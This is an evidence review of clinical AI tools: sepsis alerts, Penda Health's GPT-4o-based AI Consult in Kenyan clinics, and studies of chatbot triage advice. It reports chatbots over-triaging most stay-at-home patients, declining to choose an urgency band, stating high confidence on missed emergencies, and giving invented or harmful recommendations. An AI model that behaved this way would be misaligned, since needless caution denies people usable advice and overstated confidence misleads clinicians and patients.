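The study compared patients whose alerts got a prompt response with patients whose alerts did not. Patients were not assigned to these groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8% of sepsis patients with clear symptoms die and 12% of those with vague symptoms, regardless of how anyone responds to the alert. Clear symptoms make an alert easier to confirm, so perhaps 70% of the promptly confirmed patients have them, compared with 20% of the rest. Mortality would then be 9.2% in the first group and 11.2% in the second, an 18% relative reduction that the alert did nothing to cause.

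The bias could also run the other way if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences, but not for what a nurse noticed and never wrote down. Quick confirmation may also reflect a well-staffed ward, where patients do better anyway. And because every patient in the comparison had an alert, the result is better evidence about how staff should respond to alerts than about whether a hospital should install them. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, who developed a competing product, note in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* that reviewers have raised concerns about the TREWS control group and false positives. TREWS has better evidence of benefit than Epic's models, but the 18% is not a reliable estimate of the lives it saves.

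The company Bayesian Health sells TREWS commercially. When Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that it was expanding its use of TREWS, it cited the earlier research, which reported 82% sensitivity, detection 5.7 hours earlier, and physicians confirming one in three cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the product on 30 April 2026, and its summary (FDA, 2026) reports a slightly lower sensitivity. Physicians reviewing the records of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals identified 233 cases of sepsis, of which the software had flagged 185, or 79.4%. The company had aimed to show that the true figure was above 80%, but the confidence interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%, so it missed that goal. The FDA still cleared the device, based on its overall performance.

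Only 11.7% of the flags were correct. Counted by patient, about one in five was correct. Of 969 flagged patients, 185 had sepsis and were flagged in time, and the other 784 did not have sepsis. The "one in three" in the earlier research relied on the judgement of clinicians who had just seen the alert, which may have influenced them.

The FDA's test also counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours of onset, before or after. The software's inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, so its flags could partly reflect treatment already under way. The published summary doesn't separate flags raised before clinicians acted from those raised after. Its 79.4% is therefore not directly comparable with the 60% for Epic's new model, which had to raise its score before onset.

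### Four risk bands after a blood culture

The FDA (2024) had already authorised another tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis. It runs once, and only after a clinician has suspected an infection and ordered a blood culture. It uses up to 22 measurements to place the patient in one of four risk bands. Bhargava and colleagues' external validation covered 698 patients at three hospitals.

| Band | Patients | Had sepsis within 24 hours | Died in hospital | Likelihood ratio |
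|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 3.0% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Medium | 157 | 12.7% | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| High | 276 | 36.6% | 8.7% | 2.1 |
| Very high | 33 | 69.7% | 18.2% | 8.3 |

The likelihood ratio is the number by which a result multiplies the odds of disease. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of sepsis, a "low" result lowers that chance to about 9%. That patient may well need antibiotics, even though only 3% of patients in the low band had sepsis.

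The developers deliberately left out treatments and clinicians' judgements, which limits leakage. The tool starts from a clinician's suspicion, so it can't find patients whom nobody suspects, but it can help decide which suspected patients are safe to treat at home. The evidence for the lowest and highest risk bands is still limited. None of the 232 low-band patients died, but the true death rate could be as high as 1.6%, and the very high band held only 33 people. The study also did not examine whether the bands changed what doctors did or how patients fared.

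The FDA lists placing a patient in the wrong band as a risk of such tools, because it could lead to needless or delayed treatment. It requires makers to test on data separate from the training data and to keep checking performance after sale. Prenosis may not recalibrate its tool for each hospital, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows no change control plan (advance approval of updates) for the Bayesian Health device.

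### When a useful alert spoils the data

A sepsis alert that works changes the outcomes that later researchers use to judge it. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of sepsis without an alert, and prompt treatment after an alert prevents half of the cases. The hospital will record 150 cases instead of 300, so the model will appear to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will estimate such patients' risk at 15%. With an alert threshold of 20%, they will no longer trigger alerts, and the number of cases will return to 300 per 1,000.

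Alerts can also distort the data in the opposite direction. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if clinicians have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert prompts them to do both, so some patients may meet the definition because of the alert, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their 2026 study, but point out that sepsis rates stayed the same after the switch to the new model, and that all four health systems had already used alerts from the old one. The steady rate is only partly reassuring, because prevented cases and newly labelled ones could cancel out.

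Running a model silently, as the Boston hospitals did, avoids both distortions. But the four health systems in the 2026 study relied on their alerts for patient care and considered it unfeasible to turn them off. A silent test also can't show whether the alerts help patients.

### Comparing patients on either side of a moving threshold

A randomised trial could answer that question, but a hospital that keeps updating its model might need a new trial for every version. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) propose a cheaper design for learning systems, based on an established method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a clinic refers everyone with a risk of 10% or more to a prevention programme. Patients at 9.9% and 10.1% are almost alike, but only the second group gets the referral.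 If outcomes differ sharply between them, the referral is the likely cause.

The comparison becomes harder when the model or threshold changes in response to earlier patients. One patient's outcome can then affect whether a later patient gets the referral, and a score of 10% in March may not mean the same as 10% in September. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues therefore calculate each patient's counterfactual risks, which are the scores the patient would have had under every version of the model and threshold used during the study. Patients with nearly the same set of scores are comparable even if they came at different times. For instance, a patient at 12% gets the referral while the threshold is 10%, but a similar patient who comes after the threshold has risen to 15% does not.

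The researchers then estimate how outcomes vary with these scores, separately for patients who got the intervention and those who didn't. The gap between the two curves at a given risk score r is the effect they want:

β(r) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = r]

Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the intervention, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and R is the patient's risk score. E is the average over patients with that score.

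The method assumes that average outcomes would change smoothly with the scores, both if nobody received the intervention and if everybody did. Researchers must be able to reconstruct the old scores, so a hospital has to keep every version of its model and threshold. Clinicians and patients must not alter the inputs to push someone over the threshold, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome.

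So far the researchers have tested the design only in simulations of heart disease prevention, each with 3,000 patients. In one simulation, the threshold rose from 10% to about 18% to keep referrals at the 30% the programme could handle. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, and the true effect was 24.7. It was less accurate when the model changed. After repeated recalibration, it estimated an effect of 0.132 when the true effect was 0.090, although the confidence interval (0.039 to 0.225) included the true value. Over 2,000 repeats of each of five scenarios, the method had smaller errors than four alternatives.

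The design would be harder to apply to sepsis. It gives each patient one score at a fixed moment, such as a yearly check-up, whereas a sepsis model recalculates every 15 minutes and a patient may cross the threshold at any time. Clinicians' orders can also feed into the score, which makes the rule about inputs hard to guarantee. Because staff may ignore an alert or treat someone who never triggered one, the method would measure the effect of the alert rather than the treatment. The effect of the alert is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to keep its alerts.

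The curve for patients without the intervention also estimates the risk that a retrained model should predict. But it is reliable only near the threshold, because the patients at highest risk always trigger an alert and the hospital has no recent record of how they fare without one. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise hospitals to collect data for a while before the first update, and then to update rarely and in small steps, so that the model doesn't fit random variation.

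## Clinics in Kenya: a language model that interrupts the clinician only for serious concerns

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They diagnose and prescribe on their own for patients of all ages, and may see five or six an hour with no specialist to ask. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses a large language model to check the officer's notes during the visit and interrupts if it finds a serious problem. It covers whatever the patient came in with and returns a colour and advice, whereas a sepsis alert checks for one disease and returns a score.

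### From a button to a traffic light

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians pressed the button mainly for difficult or unclear cases. This leaves out patients whose illness looks simple but isn't, and the researchers warn that overconfident clinicians will underuse a tool that gives advice only on request.

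*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a version that checks every visit, which Penda introduced in January 2025. Whenever the clinician finishes typing the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, the record system sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Its prompt summarises Kenyan guidelines and gives examples of what should receive each colour.

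| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which the clinician may open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

In one case, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test showed anaemia. The model gave a red alert, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. The clinician could have acknowledged the alert and changed nothing.

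### What makes an alert red

Instructions in the prompt determine whether an alert is yellow or red. There is no numerical threshold, so Penda adjusts the boundary by rewriting the prompt. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always trigger a red alert because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. Missing details in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts in early testing, so Penda made that rule more lenient.

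The colour reflects how likely the clinician's notes are to contain a mistake and how badly that mistake could hurt the patient, so a very sick patient who is getting the right care should get a green tick. Korom and colleagues reserve red for a high probability or high severity of harm, and reason that red alerts are likely to be correct and can safely interrupt the clinician. This reasoning holds only when the probability is high. The threshold rule can also justify an alert for a severe but unlikely harm, and most such alerts will be false. The model doesn't report a probability, so Penda can't check its calibration directly.

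Interruptions need to be rare because staff who see too many alerts tend to dismiss them without reading them, a problem called alert fatigue. In testing, acknowledging one red alert prompted the software to check the next, unfinished part of the notes, which could set off another red alert. Penda fixed this loop. It also added the green tick, because without one clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming.

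Even so, red alerts were common. When the new version went live, the model's first response to at least one part of the record was red in about 45% of visits. That is more than twice the share of patients that Epic's first sepsis model flagged.

### Fewer errors on paper

Penda and OpenAI studied the new version in nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda gave access to 57 randomly chosen clinicians, about half of those in each clinic. For the other 49, the software ran silently and recorded the colours it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error.

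After a practice month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than clinicians without it. The study's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. The rates are high partly because the standard was strict. For example, prescribing an unnecessarily broad antibiotic counted as an error.

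Two physicians scoring the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The physicians didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult, so their disagreements should not have favoured either group.

A bigger weakness is that the physicians judged only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. The share of visits with no recorded advice or follow-up plan fell from 63% to 55%, but some clinicians may always have told parents when to bring a child back and only started writing it down. More complete notes are a less likely explanation for the fall in inappropriate prescriptions, from 59% of visits to 52%. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

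### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

In the practice month, red alerts barely changed what clinicians did. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the model's last response on any part of the record was still red. At first, 35% to 40% of visits were left in red, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts.

Penda's staff reviewed the ignored alerts and judged most of them good. They watched clinicians in every clinic and found that the software had become so slow that its advice often came too late. They rewrote parts of it. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy, so Penda coached them to type during the visit. It appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at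 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the practice month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards.

The left-in-red rate is based on the AI's own ratings, so clinicians can improve it by giving better care or by typing what the model rates well. The share of visits that started red also fell, from 45% to 35%, and Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. The physicians' scores also improved, which supports this to some extent. But the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates got worse towards the end, and may have stopped paying attention.

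Two deaths during the study illustrate the danger of alerts that clinicians do not see. An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in the practice month. The model had raised several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen, but the software did not yet display alerts reliably, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician without access to the model's alerts. The software had recorded red alerts for that visit but did not display them.

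### A trial that counted treatment failures

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily have been chance, and Penda reached only about 40% of patients. A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), aimed to measure the effect on patients properly. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. It randomised clinicians because those who switched between using the tool and working without it would carry over what they had learned from it.

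The trial used the traffic-light version, AI Consult 2.0, with a later release of GPT-4o than the 2025 study. The paper dates that release to May 2025, but the first patients enrolled on 22 April, so the trial may have started with an earlier one.

By 16 July the trial had enrolled 9,691 patients, whom research assistants telephoned 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each case. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 instead favoured AI Consult, but its 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, so the trial did not show that AI Consult reduced failures.

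Both results can be right. In a hypothetical example with two clinics, AI support lowers the failure rate by a fifth in each, but more of the AI group's patients attend the clinic where failures are common.

| Clinic | Control patients | Control failures | AI patients | AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 2,000 | 16 (0.8%) |
| High-risk | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 2,000 | 64 (3.2%) |
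| Both | 4,000 | 70 (1.75%) | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) |

The split of patients between the AI and control groups varied widely across clinics. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, which is probably why the result changed direction. After adjustment, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these are not 14 separate confirmations.

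The adjusted figure is the better estimate and corresponds to about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. It doesn't establish a benefit, because the range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", although the AI group had eight more failures than the control group. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. If some of them went elsewhere because they had become sicker, the result could change.

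The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

### Why better notes may not mean fewer failures

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits and, as in 2025, rated the AI group's notes higher, with about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for both diagnosis and treatment. Such improvements can have little effect on treatment failures within 14 days because most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. The 2025 results imply about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors led to such a failure, preventing all 72 would avoid only about 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits.

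Some errors also cause harm later or to other people. Needless antibiotics contribute to bacterial resistance, which a follow-up call two weeks later can't detect. Patients who don't get the medicine they expected may also be more likely to seek further care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients prescribed inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Counting repeat visits as a bad outcome could therefore make good prescribing look worse.

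The trial also found no clear difference between the groups in correct antibiotic use for patients with fever or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient in the AI group, and running the model cost 4 cents.

Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or were hospitalised, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. There were too few events to rule out serious harm, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the tool was outside its remit.

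### Harmful advice and automation bias

The trial's physicians looked for harm more directly by reviewing the model's advice in 1,000 red alerts. They judged 42 of the alerts to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the 1,000 alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The physicians considered 716 of these responses unjustified. At least 289 of those must have been cases in which the clinician partly followed the advice, because clinicians fully followed or ignored only 427 alerts.

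*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the older, on-request version of AI Consult in more detail. Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for a full consultation. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major concern. The most common problems were an inappropriate medicine (54 cases) and failure to mention a serious possible diagnosis (37). Fifty responses contained invented or inaccurate content. For example, the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

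Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final clinical record, 25 in full and 42 in part. Penda's follow-up found that no patient came to harm as a result. Agweyu and colleagues compare the 58% with the 22% of cases in which the AI's helpful advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than helpful advice.

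Automation bias, also a concern in the Swedish breast screening trial, may explain why clinicians follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The paper cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. It also suggests that language models could make the bias worse, because fluent text can sound more certain than it should.

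The Kenyan figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they seem. Agweyu and colleagues audited the 37 major cases and found that in most of them the model had left something out or had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "adopt" an endorsement by doing nothing, but following helpful advice usually means changing the plan. In 62% of all visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI. A clinician who never read its advice would appear to have adopted every endorsed mistake and rejected every useful correction. The 58% and the 22% therefore partly measure how often clinicians leave their notes unchanged.

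Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by physicians who had help from a chatbot from notes by physicians who did not. The classifier did little better than chance. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but a comparison of all the notes could easily miss a few cases in which a physician followed bad advice.

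### What a green tick tells the clinician

Automation bias can also cause mistakes when the AI gives no warning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a professional follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which the professional fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. A green tick could encourage omission errors if clinicians take it as confirmation that they haven't missed anything.

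Penda added the tick to show that the software had finished checking, but it's easy to take it as approval. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes the tool as a safety net that "activates only when there might be an error", which implies that there is no error when it doesn't activate. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told WEMU that AI Consult is like having a superior who says "you're doing okay".

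In the 2025 study, the physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the model's last response on the diagnosis was green, 35.3% where it was yellow and 46.2% where it was red. For treatment, the rates were 33.6%, 54.0% and 68.1%. For the choice of tests, the rate was about 30% whatever the colour. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, given how often the physicians disagreed with each other.

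Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the diagnosis ended green in roughly 1,200 of the rated visits, yellow in 1,400 and red in 300. More than a quarter of the diagnostic errors were therefore in visits with a green tick, and only about one in six were in visits left in red. Yellow visits contained the most errors, and yellow alerts can matter a great deal. Njeri described a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whose fast heart rate triggered a yellow alert. She could have ignored it, but she listened to the baby's chest and heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

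These error rates don't show how dangerous the green cases were. The trial's physicians reviewed only red alerts, and the safety study covered a version without colours. Staff safety reports from 2025 include three cases in which AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative, one involving a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Staff tend to report such cases only after someone notices a problem. The model also receives only what the clinician types, so it can return green when the clinician has overlooked a symptom.

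Penda's silent mode could help to show whether the tick makes clinicians less careful, because the software recorded green responses for clinicians who never saw them. If the tick does make clinicians less careful, those who saw it should make more errors than those who didn't in visits whose first response on the diagnosis was green. Korom and colleagues made this comparison for visits with at least one red alert, and found 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who could see the alerts. For green visits, physicians would need to check more than the notes, for example by re-examining a random sample of patients before they leave the clinic.

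## Chatbots that tell the public how urgently to seek care

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, and many people now ask a chatbot to do it at home. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In the Kenyan clinics, a clinician could reject the software's bad advice, but someone at home may have nobody to correct a chatbot's mistakes.

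Good triage advice reflects both the chance of a dangerous illness and the harm a delay would do. Researchers usually test chatbots with four risk bands: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Because chatbots return text, researchers have to use the advice to infer the threshold between two bands.

### A stress test of ChatGPT Health

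In January 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, to a limited group of users. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as pulse and blood results.

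The researchers sent ChatGPT Health each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance. Each message told ChatGPT Health to use only the information given, choose one of four letters for the risk bands, and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

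Three physicians set the correct band from clinical guidelines, and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). They accepted either of two neighbouring bands for half of the vignettes and only one band for the other half.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | 65% | |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
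| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to an emergency department now | 64 | 48% | | 52% |

Most errors were at the two extremes of urgency. When patients could stay at home, ChatGPT Health usually advised them to see a doctor, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it sent none of them to an emergency department. Responses to these patients were too urgent 95% of the time without measurements and 34% of the time with them.

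The researchers also checked a banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line. It appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and did not follow the level of risk. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no measurements and in none when it included normal blood results, even though such results don't make a suicidal patient any safer.

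### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The 52% under-triage rate comes from 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes, which described an asthma attack and a case of ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The rate would have been 88% if the test had included only the asthma patient, and 16% if it had included only the ketoacidosis patient.

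Before publication, a referee pointed out that only four of the vignettes with one right answer were emergencies, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. In response, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these cases to an emergency department. When these were combined with the two emergency illnesses in the original test, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. However, the extra test took place about two weeks later, and OpenAI may have updated the software in between. After seeing the new results, the referee added that the figure of 960 responses overstated the size of the original test, because most changes to a vignette hardly affected the advice.

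Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is developing. Their asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version of the case that included measurements, blood carbon dioxide was slightly high, which can mean that breathing is about to fail. Mount Sinai's announcement, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), notes that ChatGPT Health identified such warning signs in its explanation but still advised waiting. In several replies it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a sign that the attack was not immediately life-threatening. The researchers' conclusion is plausible, but two illnesses are too few to establish it.

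### A relative who plays the symptoms down

For vignettes with two acceptable bands, the researchers compared each response with the advice for the same vignette without added details. The advice differed in 32 of 240 responses when the vignette included a reassuring comment from a friend or relative, and in 8 of 240 when it did not. The researchers report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

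The share of responses with a change rose fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%, so a change did not become almost 12 times as likely. The odds ratio calculated directly from the counts is about 4.5, while the 11.7 comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios. The changes went both ways, with 21 of the 40 towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 responses fell below the lowest acceptable band. In vignettes with one right answer, the comment made no clear difference. Under-triage was slightly more common for Black patients, but the data are too sparse to tell whether race mattered.

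### The same vignettes in four formats

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the test of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that the tool is for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it. Neither side had data from real use, but Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that results would probably be worse for real users than for the vignettes, because real users' messages are less complete.

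Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the format mattered. They gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats:

- the exact prompt from the original study
- the original wording without the instructions about how to answer, so that the model replied in free text
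- a rewrite in a patient's natural wording, also with a free-text reply
- the same natural wording, with a reply of one letter

A physician checked that the rewrites kept the same facts and urgency, and the researchers replaced eight that did not. Two language models judged which band each free-text reply belonged to. Overall accuracy varied little between formats, from 79% to 84%, but under-triage on the four emergency vignettes varied more. The table gives two numbers where the judges disagreed.

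| Emergency vignette | Exact prompt | Original wording, free text | Natural wording, free text | Natural wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 12 | 5 or 1 of 6 | 9 or 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 0 of 12 | 1 or 0 of 6 | 5 or 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 8 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
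| Share under-triaged | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

### Why "today" counted as a failure

With natural wording and free text, the judges put every under-triaged reply in the band for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the replies usually advised faster care than that. For ketoacidosis without measurements, they typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now and be seen today, and to go to an emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. For asthma without measurements, they advised care within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

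None of the four bands covers same-day care. The judges were also told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions, so they chose the less urgent of the two nearest bands. When the models had to choose a letter themselves for the ketoacidosis patient, they chose the emergency department every time. It therefore seems that the judges rounded same-day advice down and the models rounded it up.

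About 60% of the free-text replies made more urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have, such as a blood glucose reading, and 37% included a question for the patient. How safe such advice is depends on what the patient does next. A single letter can't distinguish between someone who checks their ketones at once and could be on the way to hospital within minutes, and someone who remembers only "today" and might wait until the evening.

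The correct answer for the asthma case is also in dispute. A physician who audited a sample of the replies rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. The original study made the symptom-only version by removing the measurements, including the worrying carbon dioxide level, but kept the emergency label. One physician's opinion doesn't outweigh those of the three who set that label, but the disagreement matters because asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures in the original study.

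### What the replication can't show

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. Their results can't show that it was safe, because a product adds its own instructions and safeguards to the underlying model. They also used only the basic version of each vignette, without the 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four basic emergency vignettes, so the 17% should be compared with 25%, not 52%. The 17% and the 25% each come from a single vignette.

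Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that identical advice scored differently as a letter and as prose. However, each format produced new replies, and a model may give more urgent advice when it has to choose a letter. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

Free text does not always make models look worse. In an earlier experiment, the researchers gave five models a different description of an asthma attack 25 times in each format. Three of the models each chose the letter for emergency care at most six times, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in their own words. The other two recommended it every time in both formats. Therefore, no simple correction would convert a score from one format into a score for another.

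### Chatbots that lean towards urgent care

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, sent the original 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches the medical literature before it answers. It under-triaged emergencies in 8 of 64 responses (12.5%), all to prompts without measurements. Reassuring comments had no clear effect. But it over-triaged 68% of patients who could stay at home, about as many as ChatGPT Health. The emergencies were the same two illnesses as in the original study, so this comparison is no stronger than that study.

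OpenEvidence also declined to choose a band in 65 of the 960 responses, always for less urgent cases without measurements. Jia and colleagues count these deferrals separately from errors. A doctor can respond to a deferral by taking the patient's blood pressure, but a member of the public may not know what to do next.

Psychiatric emergencies are a harder test in one respect, because often no blood test or scan can settle how urgent a case is. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested the chatbots on 112 vignettes, 28 of them emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), always by advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of the 786 errors across all urgency levels, 763 overstated the urgency. Accuracy was lowest, at 20%, for patients who needed an assessment within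 a week. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.

The 95% confidence interval for the 5.5% is 1.8% to 15.9%. It would have been roughly 4% to 8% if the 415 responses had been independent, but they came from asking 15 chatbots about the same 28 patients, which gives less information than asking about 415 different patients.

The chatbots also rated their own confidence as "high" in 96% of responses, including all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of the missed psychiatric emergencies. In the ChatGPT Health study, stated confidence averaged 79% for correct responses and 76% for wrong ones, and did not predict which responses to the same vignette were correct.

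Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that left out the four bands and asked for one sentence of advice. The chatbots recommended immediate assessment in 96% of emergencies, compared with 94% before. The format made little difference here, perhaps because the messages, at a typical length of 564 words, contained everything needed to judge the case.

### How cautious should a chatbot be?

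A chatbot's advice depends both on how well it recognises an emergency and on how likely an emergency must be before it sends someone to hospital. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They asked a model for the probability that a patient in the original vignettes needed emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. They then worked out which probability threshold best explained the advice.

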